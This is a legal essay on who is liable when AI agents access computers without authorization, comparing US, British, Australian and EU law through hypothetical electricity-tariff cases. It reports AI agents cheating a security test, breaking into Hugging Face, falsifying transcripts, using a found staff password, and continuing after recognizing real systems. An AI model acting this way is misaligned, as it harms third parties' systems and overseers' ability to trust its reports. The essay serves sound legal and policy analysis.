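Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they get others to commit. If a man sends a small child into a shop to bring him a watch, and the child doesn't know this is theft, the man is the thief and the child is his "innocent agent". The federal provision against willfully causing a crime works similarly. This approach fits AI agents well when a guilty person is directing them, such as a stranger who plants instructions in a web page.

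In Case 4, by contrast, the people are innocent, and the software does what would be a crime if a person did it. The innocent-agent doctrine lets a court attribute an act to someone who already has a guilty mind, and here nobody has one. The rules on helping with a crime don't make the people liable either. As Just Security notes in a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, those rules generally require proof of a specific intent to further the crime.

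One could look for the intent that the law requires in the agent itself. Above the Law, a legal news site, stressed that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat the test and quoted the company's description of them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* interprets the site as treating the models' purpose as the required intent.

The agents arguably had something like an intention. They pursued a goal over several days, and some considered whether their actions were allowed. If intent means choosing an act because it leads to a goal, they intended to get into Hugging Face. This is much less certain if intent also requires some understanding of why the act is wrong.

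The Mondaq article adds that an agent's decisions are mostly opaque, so prosecutors could not prove its intent even if the law recognized it. That objection has weakened, because many agents write out their reasoning as they work and investigators have now read a lot of it. These records are imperfect, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its choice, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts. The records may also become harder to read. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, describes an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English.

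A court that found intent in an agent would still need a defendant. The Ninth Circuit regards an assistant as a tool, and a tool can't be prosecuted. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* goes too far in objecting that treating the model as the one with the intent basically makes it a person. Courts have long asked whether a dog had vicious tendencies before holding its owner liable, without concluding that the dog had rights. Congress could similarly make companies answer for their agents' purposes. Until it does, an agent's intention will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", as former Justice Department official Kiran Raj put it.

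At the Senate hearing that Liu covered, on September 30, 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The comparison is effective because it shows how much of the crime is already on record, but it adds a human mind, which is the element in dispute. It also proves less about OpenAI than it seems to. A company is criminally liable for what an employee does on its behalf and within the scope of his job. If 700 employees had ignored the rules of a test, broken into another company to learn how the test would be graded, and then tried to hide it, they would have been cheating their employer. The indictment Ohm imagines would name the employees, and OpenAI might appear in it as another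 victim. Ohm told the senators that criminal statutes traditionally depend on human intent and that new laws were needed, so he didn't treat the comparison as settling the law.

Leonard Bailey, who once ran the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, was more definite, telling Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. An amendment would also be difficult to draft. One about AI agents would have to define them, and one that covered all software might criminalize anyone whose script had a bad enough bug.

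Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. A California court may now have to decide, because the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face incident, Liu reports. The group sued under the state's computer-access law and wants an injunction against unauthorized access by the company or its agents, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because the California statute uses the word "knowingly", an argument like Kajunju's may have a better chance under it than under § 1030(a)(2).

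### The electricity cases under an intent standard

The results for the customer who wants a cheaper tariff are mostly simple.

| | What the customer intended | What the provider knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the assistant switches the tariff | The switch | That its agent does such tasks | No violation, since the supplier permits it |
| Case 2: the supplier forbids AI agents | The switch | The ban, if the supplier sent it a letter | The provider has the required intent, if it is the one gaining access |
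| Case 3: the assistant also cancels the gas | The switch only | Nothing about the cancellation | Nobody intended any unauthorized access |
| Case 4: the assistant uses a staff password | The switch only | Nothing about the password | Nobody intended the break-in |

A provider in Case 2 that sends its agent in after reading the letter intends to enter and knows that the supplier objects, so its state of mind won't protect it. It can still argue that the objection has no legal effect, or that the customer, not the provider, gained access. The customer is safer because she may never have seen the ban, and even if she knowingly broke the supplier's terms, prosecutors would not charge her for that alone.

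The standard gives the right result for the customer in Case 4. She could not have predicted that the assistant would find a staff password, and if the law judged her by the assistant's actions, she could face up to a year in prison. Few people could safely give an agent an open-ended task under such a rule. The standard also protects a company that made an honest mistake about whether a test network was connected to the internet.

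In Case 4, however, the supplier cannot recover the cost of finding out what the assistant did in its billing system if nobody had the required intent, because a civil claim under the CFAA depends on a violation. Hugging Face would have the same problem if it sued OpenAI under the statute, however much it had spent on rebuilding its machines. The offense of recklessly causing damage wouldn't help, because it also requires intentional access.

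An intent standard also does not distinguish careful providers from careless ones. One provider may have spent months testing whether its assistant would use passwords it came across, while another released its assistant without checking. If neither meant its assistant to enter the billing system, both have the same defense.

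## Standards that look at conduct and care

To tell a careful provider from a careless one, a court has to set aside what each intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should do this. AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intention may let people escape liability by handing a job to a program.

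Ayres and Balkin propose two approaches that don't require proof of actual intent. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could hold the people who design, train and use the program to a standard of behavior, usually reasonable care, regardless of what they intended, as negligence law already does. They add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

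Their examples are defamation and copyright. They compare a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone to a badly designed product rather than a malicious journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. The same question applies to Case 4, where the electricity customer's assistant uses a staff password to enter her supplier's billing system. A court would ask what the assistant's provider had done to stop it from using passwords it came across.

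Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects their premise, arguing that an agent able to pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Objective standards still make sense even if the premise is wrong, because the people who would pay damages are those who built or used the agent, and its intentions are poor evidence of how careful they were.

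### Strict liability and trespass

Under strict liability, the provider pays if its assistant enters the billing system, however careful the provider was. This helps a supplier who has seen only the intrusion and would otherwise have to find out how the provider tested its product. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

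Ramakrishnan has a similar concern. Much of the benefit of an AI model goes to people who never pay its developer, but strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm, so the developer might hold back products that do more good than damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that strict liability would impede the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk.

The cost of strict liability depends on how often agents intrude. Suppose an assistant enters a forbidden system once in a million tasks and each intrusion costs the system's owner $50,000. Strict liability would add five cents to the cost of a task, which a provider could build into its price. At one intrusion in 10,000 tasks, it would add $5, and few people would pay that to have software compare tariffs, though an agent that intrudes that often arguably shouldn't be on sale. The real rate for everyday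 errands is unknown, so neither providers nor insurers can be confident which figure is closer.

Trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property, including computers, already resembles strict liability in one respect. The owner must show that the defendant meant to interfere with the property, but an honest mistake about whose it was is no defense. In *Ranson v. Kitner*, a nineteenth-century Illinois case, hunters shot a dog they honestly believed was a wolf and had to pay its owner. Anthropic's position is a little like theirs, since Anthropic wrongly thought the target it told Claude to attack was fictional. OpenAI has a better defense because it never meant its agents to touch Hugging Face's servers.

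However, the tort requires harm to the property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had emailed criticism of the company to thousands of its employees. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. The time employees lost and the money Intel spent trying to block the messages did not count. An assistant that looks at some billing records doesn't slow the supplier's computers down either, so the supplier would probably lose, even after paying engineers to establish what the assistant had seen.

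*Hamidi* also weakens Truth on the Market's suggestion that property and contract law could handle disputes like Amazon's. Amazon's main complaint is that it loses control over who shops in its store, and under *Hamidi* that is not an injury to its servers. An owner has a stronger claim against heavy traffic. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal trial court barred a company from running automated searches of eBay, partly because similar searches by others might harm eBay's system.

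### Judging the agent as if it were a person

In an Australian case that Axios reports, a man asked an AI agent for help getting into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and gave him another customer's spot. If a friend had done that for him, people would call it hacking. One could therefore judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it, and hold a company or user responsible for the result. Paul Ohm relied on the same comparison when he suggested to the Senate reading "AI agent" as "OpenAI employee". The law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, that the CFAA would likely prohibit what the agents did in that intrusion if a human had done it.

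This standard is milder than strict liability because it excuses acts that would be innocent in a person. If a fault on the supplier's website sent the assistant to another customer's bill, the provider would owe nothing. Legislation introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 takes this approach. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind".

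*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a court could assess the agent's state of mind. The court might treat the agent as knowing any information it was given during the task. It could use the agent's instructions as evidence of its aims, and its written reasoning as evidence of what it expected to happen. Researchers may eventually be able to read some of this from the model's internal workings. A court using these methods would have little difficulty assessing the state of mind of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that it was in a real company's systems and carried on.

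Their main proposal is that the law should give AI agents duties but no rights, and should require companies to design agents that obey those duties, at least where the stakes are high. Agents would serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

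O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned with governments, because legal immunities often protect officials from liability afterward. Their proposal would also help with Case 4, in which the agent called its access to Hugging Face arguably unauthorized and then went ahead. That agent already knew enough about the law to behave better. OpenAI's published rules for its models already tell them to comply with applicable laws, so the difficulty is getting them to comply reliably.

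The proposal works less well when the law is unclear. In Case 2, where the supplier forbids AI agents, a law-following assistant would have to decide whether the ban makes its access unauthorized, a question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. Stopping whenever a website objects would give every website a veto, but continuing would mean taking a legal risk on behalf of a customer who may not know about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in some situations, but that would be expensive for a task as small as changing an electricity tariff.

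Vague instructions make it harder to say what a reasonable assistant would do. A human assistant told to find a cheaper electricity tariff would clearly be at fault for canceling the gas. But if the instruction were "Sort out my energy bills", signing a two-year contract with an exit fee could be careless or shrewd. Some scholars would compare an AI system's error rate with that of people doing the same work. Ramakrishnan objects that the comparison becomes circular once most people do the work with the same AI system. General-purpose assistants also do combinations of tasks that no human profession does, so there may be no one to compare them with.

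He would have courts look at the developer's conduct instead. For the energy bills, a court could ask whether the provider had made its assistant check with the customer before taking steps that are hard to undo. The court could answer that question even if reasonable people would disagree about the two-year contract.

### Reasonable care

Under negligence law, people are liable for harm that they could have foreseen and that reasonable care would have prevented. *Operational Agency* (2026) doubts that this standard can handle autonomous systems, because the user can say her instructions were lawful and the developer can say it only made a general-purpose tool. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, many of which its user could not have foreseen.

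The objection is persuasive for users but much less so for providers. Negligence usually requires a person to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. A provider needed only to realize that agents sometimes use credentials they find, not that its assistant would find this password in this document. Since July 2026, it has been difficult for any provider to say it didn't know that agents do this. The electricity customer, who only asked for a cheaper tariff, had little reason to think about billing systems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that users' responsibility will grow as the dangers become better known.

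Reasonable care would depend on the situation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as one event, because different controls failed in each. Anthropic could have checked that its test machines were offline. The institute had deliberately put its machines online, so it needed some way to keep the model within the scope of the exercise. A consumer assistant might need a rule against using any credential that its user didn't supply. For Case 3, *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests the useful precaution of having software compare the agent's actions with the goals its user expressed. The paper treats the lack of such a check as a design defect for which the developer is liable.

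A supplier would struggle to prove what happened at the provider. Ramakrishnan proposes that anyone who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The law professor Anat Lior made a similar point to Axios, saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. Using a staff password is about as clear a malfunction as running a red light. The exit fee is a less clear case, so the customer would need evidence about how the provider designed its assistant.

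A bigger obstacle is that negligence law mainly protects people from injury and property damage. It rarely compensates someone who has only lost money, unless they had a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. In Case 4, the customer has a contract with the provider but the supplier doesn't, and the cost of an investigation is a purely financial loss. The supplier may therefore have no claim under current law, because the CFAA requires an intent that nobody had, trespass requires harm to the computers, and negligence doesn't normally cover this kind of loss.

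Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by having courts borrow from the CFAA and recognize a duty to take care not to release an agent that does what the statute forbids people to do. The supplier would still have to prove carelessness, but it would no longer need to find a person who intended the break-in. This would be a new duty, though he finds some support for it in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). In that case, New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them. The bank knew, or should have known, that he was likely to commit fraud. On that reasoning, a provider that had been warned about its assistant would be easier to sue.

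Plaintiffs are already making arguments about care. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a claim against OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law. Among other things, the claim alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safety, security and monitoring. Alston & Bird point to another California law, under which a company that developed or used an AI system generally cannot avoid civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously, though the law does not impose strict liability.

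### Recklessness and the CFAA's damage offenses

A reckless person knows about a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. They need not want or expect the harm. Recklessness therefore depends partly on state of mind, but it is much easier to prove than intent. One of the CFAA's three damage offenses in § 1030(a)(5) uses this standard.

| Offense | What the person must do knowingly or intentionally | What is required about the damage | Maximum prison term for a first offense |
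|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Send a program, information, code or command | He intends it | 10 years |
| (B) | Access a protected computer without authorization | He causes it recklessly | 5 years |
| (C) | Access a protected computer without authorization | He causes it, even by accident, and it leads to loss | 1 year |

The maximums for (A) and (B) apply if the offense causes one of six listed harms, such as $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers within a year. Otherwise the maximum is one year. (A) carries much longer terms if someone is seriously hurt or killed. Under the U.S. Code, a person causes damage if he corrupts data, software or a computer system, or makes any of them less available.

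Cohen and colleagues think (B) could apply to the AI companies. In their view, a company might recklessly disregard a known risk if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, turned off the model's safeguards and left it with even restricted internet access. They suggest both prosecutors and civil plaintiffs could use this theory.

However, (B) requires two states of mind. A U.S. Department of Justice manual labels the offense "Intentional Access and Reckless Damage". A person must break in on purpose and also be reckless about the damage. OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would break in anywhere, but the statute doesn't punish that. (C) also requires intentional access. (A) doesn't require access, but it covers only people who intend the damage. Each offense therefore requires an intention that a company surprised by its own agents doesn't have.

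(B) and (C) also don't cover people who exceed their authorization. In Case 3, the assistant cancels the customer's gas contract. If her login authorizes the assistant to use her account, neither offense applies, even if the provider had planned the cancellation.

The theory could work if a court adopted Ayres and Balkin's idea of ascribing intentions. The court would presume that the agents intended to enter Hugging Face, attribute that intention to OpenAI, and ask whether OpenAI had been reckless about the damage. But it would then be presuming a missing element of a crime, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity shows that judges are reluctant to extend this statute. As it stands, (B) seems to cover a company only once someone there knows that its agents are inside another organization's computers and lets them continue.

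If a law did punish recklessness about the break-in, liability would depend heavily on what warnings the company had received. Alston & Bird list ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and excessive permissions as facts that could change the analysis. OpenAI had several warnings. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that a May 11 paper on ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had OpenAI staff among its authors. The paper reported that GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags, 90 of which didn't count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. This gave OpenAI reason to expect that agents would ignore the rules of the test, but not that they would leave the test network. OpenAI had a more direct warning in late May, when its staff saw an agent reach the internet. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether anyone at the company then understood that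 outsiders were at risk.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defense to recklessness. But if a company wrote that its agents might escape and then relied on a single barrier, the analysis is evidence that it knew about the risk. Companies may respond by writing less down. A negligence standard gives them less reason to do so, since it makes a company liable for risks it should have discovered as well as those it knew about. But Ramakrishnan thinks that any liability after the fact gives developers some reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers, so he wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers do both.

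### Cases 3 and 4 under each standard

The table shows whether the provider would be liable under a law that used each standard. To make the differences clearer, it varies whether the provider had been warned that its assistant had done something similar before, and whether the assistant asked the customer to confirm the step. If it did ask, she read the question, understood it and agreed. In Case 3 the provider would be liable to the customer, who has lost her gas contract, and in Case 4 to the supplier.

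| | Strict liability | As if a person had done it | Negligence | Recklessness | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3: no warning, didn't ask | Yes | Yes | Depends on its testing and design | No | No |
| Case 3: warned, didn't ask | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it ignored the warning | No |
| Case 3: asked, with or without a warning | No | No | No | No | No |
| Case 4: no warning, didn't ask | Yes | Yes | Depends on its testing and design | No | No |
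| Case 4: warned, didn't ask | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it ignored the warning | No |
| Case 4: no warning, asked | Yes | Yes | Depends on its testing and design | No | No, but the customer is |
| Case 4: warned, asked | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | No, but the customer is |

Under an intent test, the provider is not liable in any row of the table, even if it ignored a warning. Under strict liability, it is liable whether or not it was warned. Only negligence and recklessness standards give it a legal reason to act on a warning. Strict liability still gives it a financial reason, because preventing the next intrusion may cost less than paying for it.

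The customer's confirmation turns Case 3 into an ordinary use of an agent, but it doesn't authorize the access in Case 4, because she has no right to approve the use of a staff password. Under an intent test, agreeing makes her an intruder, while the provider whose software found the password and offered to use it avoids liability. A provider could protect itself by having its assistant ask about everything. A negligence test gives a better result because a reasonable provider wouldn't let its assistant make that offer. Asking is some evidence of care, which makes recklessness less certain in the last row, but the proper precaution is to prevent the offer.

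### Why crimes and civil claims need different standards

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant and can send him to prison, while damages move a loss from one party to another. The supplier has paid for its investigation whether the provider was malicious or careless, and the provider was the one that could have prevented the intrusion. So one can think the provider should pay damages without thinking any of its engineers should go to prison.

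The CFAA can't easily draw that distinction, because a civil claim under § 1030(g) requires a violation of the same provisions that define the crimes. A court that relaxed the intent requirement so that Hugging Face could recover its costs would also be relaxing it for prosecutors. Reading the statute narrowly to protect people from prison leaves victims uncompensated.

Ayres and Balkin's reply to the argument about discouraging useful activity is also a much better defense of civil liability than of criminal punishment. They say the law requires a guilty mind largely to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to prove that the speaker had some awareness of the threat, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may stay silent. An AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into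 silence, but the people who build it can be frightened, and they are the ones who would be prosecuted.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a security test, to learn how dangerous its models were, and society benefits when companies find that out before they release a model. If an honest mistake about a network connection could lead to prison, some companies would test less. Liability in damages is less threatening, and it needn't penalize the test itself. A company that took reasonable care to contain the agents could run the same test without fear.

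Ayres and Balkin note that a 2023 bill in Congress on AI in finance would have removed the need to prove a guilty mind in civil cases over securities violations, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar rule for access, the supplier could recover by proving the intrusion, unless the provider showed that it had been careful. Placing that burden on the provider seems fair, since it has the records of its own testing.

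Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be a criminal offense to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm. Recklessness is the better threshold because it would exclude an engineer who wrongly believed a machine was offline, but not an executive who knew that agents were getting out and kept the test running. The offense would have to concern running or releasing the agent, because if it required the defendant to have accessed the victim's computer, prosecutors would face the same obstacle as under (B).

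## How Britain, Australia and the European Union draw the line

Britain has no offense of negligently or recklessly releasing such a system. Its main hacking statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, seems not to cover intrusions that nobody asked for, much like the CFAA. But Britain, Australia and the European Union define unauthorized access differently from the United States and from one another, and some of those differences could change the result for an agent working in a customer's account. It is hard to predict how courts will apply these definitions. These laws create crimes but, unlike § 1030(g), give system owners no right to sue, so companies rarely take disputes to court under them.

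### Britain: consent to a kind of access

Under section 1 of the British Act, a person commits an offense if he "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access he intends is unauthorized, and he knows that it is. He can be guilty even if he fails to get access or the data isn't behind a password. The maximum sentence is two years.

This wording largely avoids the question that decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The computer that performs the function can be any computer, including the defendant's own. When Perplexity's servers work out directions for a customer's browser, Perplexity has caused a computer to perform a function, and a prosecutor could argue that it did so to open pages in the customer's Amazon account. Section 1 also covers people who intend to "enable" access, so a British court might not need to decide whether Perplexity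 or the customer gained entry before considering whether the access was authorized.

Under the Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular data or computer. Someone who sends out an agent to get into whatever it can find therefore has the required intent, a point that American lawyers have to infer from *Morris*. This provision doesn't help with the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI doesn't appear to have intended any unauthorized access, as Mishcon de Reya points out. Anthropic's staff lacked the required knowledge because they thought their target was fictional.

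Under section 17(5), access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and does not have consent to it from anyone who is. British courts at first disagreed about what counts as a kind of access. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two married police officers had operators look up two cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, held that this was not an offense. The officers were entitled to obtain that sort of data, and the court thought the Act was aimed at hackers, not at people who misuse information they are allowed to see. That reading would have given British law the same result as *Van Buren* more than twenty years earlier.

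The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected that reading in *Ex parte Allison* (1999). Joan Ojomo, a credit analyst at American Express in Florida, could open any customer's account on her computer, but her employer let her work only on the accounts it assigned. She opened other accounts and passed the details to Allison and others, who used them to forge cards and withdraw cash. The United States wanted Britain to extradite Allison, so the Lords had to decide whether Ojomo's access would have been unauthorized under the British Act. They held that it would, because permission to open some accounts does not extend to similar ones. Permission to view data also may not include permission to copy or alter it.

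The Lords thought the result in *Bignell* might still be right, because on one view of the facts the officers had only asked an operator for information, and the operator was authorized to answer officers' requests. Extending that reasoning would be risky, since anyone could then avoid the offense by getting an authorized employee to do the search. The reasoning also doesn't help an AI assistant's provider, because the assistant has no authority of its own.

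Since *Allison*, an employer's instructions can determine whether access is a crime in Britain, even if no code enforces them. A British police officer who did what Van Buren did would probably be guilty if his force let officers use the database only for police work.

*DPP v Lennon* (2006) concerned implied consent. David Lennon, a teenager whose employer had dismissed him, used a program to send the company about five million emails. A youth court judge found that he had no case to answer because the company's server existed to receive email, so the company had consented to each message. The Divisional Court disagreed, holding that the company's consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt its system and that the judge should have considered the emails together. It compared the company to a householder, who impliedly consents to visitors walking up the path but not to burglars or to someone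 choking the letterbox with rubbish. The court suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had sought permission first. He was charged under section 3, which concerns interference with computers, but the Act uses a similar idea of consent for access.

Many websites have no stated policy on AI agents, and an owner might well let a customer's assistant change her tariff if asked. In Case 2 the supplier has already refused. But Lennon set out to disrupt a system, while the assistant uses the tariff page as intended, so the decision may not help an owner that merely dislikes a visitor's software. The decision is more useful against a provider whose agents together overload a site, even if each agent acts for a willing customer.

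The Home Office began reviewing the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in 2021, but the review has so far not changed section 1. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for security researchers. That would protect people who look for flaws in other companies' systems, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible when an agent breaks in unasked. In August 2026, the Act's official online text showed no outstanding changes to section 1.

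After the summer's incidents, the government turned to other laws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous agents and to look at how companies should report them, including near misses. A week later, ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help the government understand how AI incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The October budget added a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the pledge took up one bullet point in a 166-page document. The pledge concerns insecure products, and an assistant that breaks into somebody else's system may not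 count as an insecure product.

### Australia: two parties can cause the same access

The *Cybercrime Act 2001* put Australia's main federal hacking offenses into the country's Criminal Code. Section 478.1 applies to a person who intentionally causes access to "restricted data", or modifies it, knowing he is not authorized to do so. AustLII's legal guide *Computer-Based Crime* explains that this means data behind an access control system, such as a password. The maximum sentence is two years, as in Britain.

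Under section 476.2, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to cause it, but not "merely because he or she has an ulterior purpose". Australia's Parliament thus enacted roughly the rule that the US Supreme Court reached twenty years later. The word "merely" leaves some room for argument. If a police force entitles its officers to search a database only for police work, a prosecutor can argue that a private search was unauthorized because it fell outside that entitlement, not merely because of the officer's motive.

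Under the ulterior-purpose rule, a provider that opens a customer's bills at her request would not be acting without authorization merely because it also hopes to train its next model on them. The rule wouldn't help if the provider came back a month later with her password, because by then it would have no entitlement of its own to open the bills, whatever its purpose.

Under section 476.2(3), a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it". The Ninth Circuit chose between the customer and Perplexity, but an Australian court could find that both caused the access, and whose machine the browser ran on would matter little. The rule also applies to the staff password in Case 4, where the provider surely contributed substantially to the intrusion by supplying and running the assistant. The customer's request contributed too, though a court might think it too remote to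 count.

However, causing the access is only part of the offense. The law firm Sparke Helmore's article *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that prosecutors may struggle to prove intent when a model acts on its own. Section 477.2, which carries up to ten years in prison, accepts recklessness only for the effect on the data. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Computer Offences*, the person must still knowingly cause an unauthorized modification. In the CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage, recklessness likewise applies only to the damage, not to the unauthorized access.

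### The European Union: getting past a security measure

Directive 2013/40 requires EU member states to punish attacks on information systems. Article 3 covers intentional access "without right" to all or part of a system, if the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is without right if national law doesn't permit it and neither the owner nor "another right holder of the system or of part of it" has authorized it.

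Recital 17, in the directive's explanatory introduction, says that breaking terms of service or an employer's policy should not lead to criminal liability when the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorized. It also excludes liability for people who don't know they lack authorization. This answers much of what *Van Buren* left open in footnote 8. But recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding like articles, and the directive sets only a minimum, so member states can adopt stricter laws.

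German law requires the offender to overcome a protection against access, but German courts accept a weak one. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a software company's database. While investigating a fault for a client, he had found the password in readable form inside the company's program. The court treated the password as a protection even though it was easy to find, and a higher court upheld the conviction. A staff password left in a shared document, as in Case 4, would probably count as a protection too.

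French law applies even to systems without security measures, and it punishes people who fraudulently remain in a system as well as those who fraudulently enter it. The blogger Olivier Laurelli reached a French food safety agency's internal documents through a Google search. The courts acquitted him of fraudulent entry because a fault in the agency's site had let him in. But he kept downloading after noticing that the site asked visitors to log in, and in 2015 France's highest court upheld his conviction for remaining. That offense closely describes what Claude Opus 4.7 did when it recognized a real company's systems and carried on, though prosecutors would still need a human defendant who knew the access was unauthorized.

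### The electricity cases under four laws

In the table, the assistant uses the customer's own login in Cases 2 and 3. The supplier in Case 2 has told the provider in writing that it doesn't allow AI agents, but it has not blocked them. The EU column applies the directive's minimum rule. "Untested" means no court has considered the result for an AI agent.

| | CFAA | Britain | Australia | European Union |
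|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: the assistant switches the tariff although the supplier forbids agents | Provider probably not liable if the agent runs in the customer's browser (Ninth Circuit, preliminary ruling); at risk if the browser runs on its own servers (untested) | Provider may commit an offense, since it knows the supplier refuses consent (untested) | Provider may commit an offense, since the account is behind a password and it helps cause the access (untested) | Probably no offense, since a valid login infringes no security measure (untested) |
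| Case 3: the assistant also cancels the gas | Probably no violation (untested) | No offense; nobody knowingly did anything unauthorized (untested) | No offense, for the same reason (untested) | No offense; nobody intended it (untested) |
| Case 4: the assistant uses a staff password | Unauthorized, but nobody intended the access (untested) | Unauthorized, but nobody intended or knew of it (untested) | Unauthorized, and the provider may have caused it, but without intent (untested) | A security measure is infringed, but not intentionally (untested) |

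The laws differ most in Case 2, partly because they have different tests for barriers. In Australia, the test is whether the data is behind a barrier, and the data in the customer's account is. Under the directive, somebody must have infringed the barrier, and an assistant that logs in with the password the customer gave it arguably hasn't. If the supplier also blocked AI software and the provider disguised its agent to get through, European courts would face the same dispute as American courts over whether the block is a security measure or just a preference about software.

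In Britain, access can be an offence even when no barrier protects the data, which matters for public pages. American courts have suggested that anyone's software may read a public price list, and Australian law and the directive lead to the same result because nothing restricts the data. In Britain, the reader relies on the owner's implied consent, which a letter might withdraw. A shop that sent such a letter could argue that a provider commits a crime by sending agents to look at publicly visible prices. The wording of the Act allows this argument, though no court has accepted it for an AI agent and prosecutors might well decline such a case.

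The laws also differ in how much room they leave for the customer's consent. Under British law, consent can come from "any person" entitled to control access of the relevant kind. The supplier is one such person, and the customer may be another, since she decides who sees her bills. If so, her permission would be enough and the supplier's letter would change nothing. The directive refers to a right holder "of part of" a system, which supports a similar argument about her account. Under Australian law, the test is only whether the person was entitled to cause the access, and the law does not say who confers the entitlement.

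The argument is better than anything the CFAA's text offers a provider, but I don't expect it to succeed easily in Britain. In *Allison*, controlling access meant having the power to authorize or forbid it. The supplier can close the account and the customer can't overrule it, so she looks more like someone with permission to use the system than someone who controls it. Her case would be stronger if the supplier let her appoint other people to manage the account, because she would then have some control over access.

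### When nobody intended the break-in

None of the four laws clearly punishes the provider in Case 4, but the directive and the Australian Criminal Code have rules on companies that supervise badly.

Article 10 of the directive requires member states to make a company liable if a senior person's "lack of supervision or control" allowed somebody under the company's authority to commit an offense for its benefit. The rule fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly, despite the apparent lack of supervision, because it requires a person to have committed an offense, and an AI agent is not a person. The intrusion also brought OpenAI no benefit. Article 10 would fit better if an engineer deliberately let an agent continue inside another company's system to get a useful result, and the responsible managers weren't watching.

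Australian law gives prosecutors more ways to prove a company's intent. Under section 12.3 of the Criminal Code, a company has the required intent if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted an offense. A prosecutor can prove permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated violations, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance. Together with the rule on substantial contribution, this might support a case against a company that launches agents, sees them escape and keeps the tests running. Its employees' conduct helped cause the access, and its tolerance of the escapes might establish the intent. But careless testing is not the same as tolerating hacking, and a court would have to decide how much the company had to know before its culture could count as intent when none of its employees had that intent.

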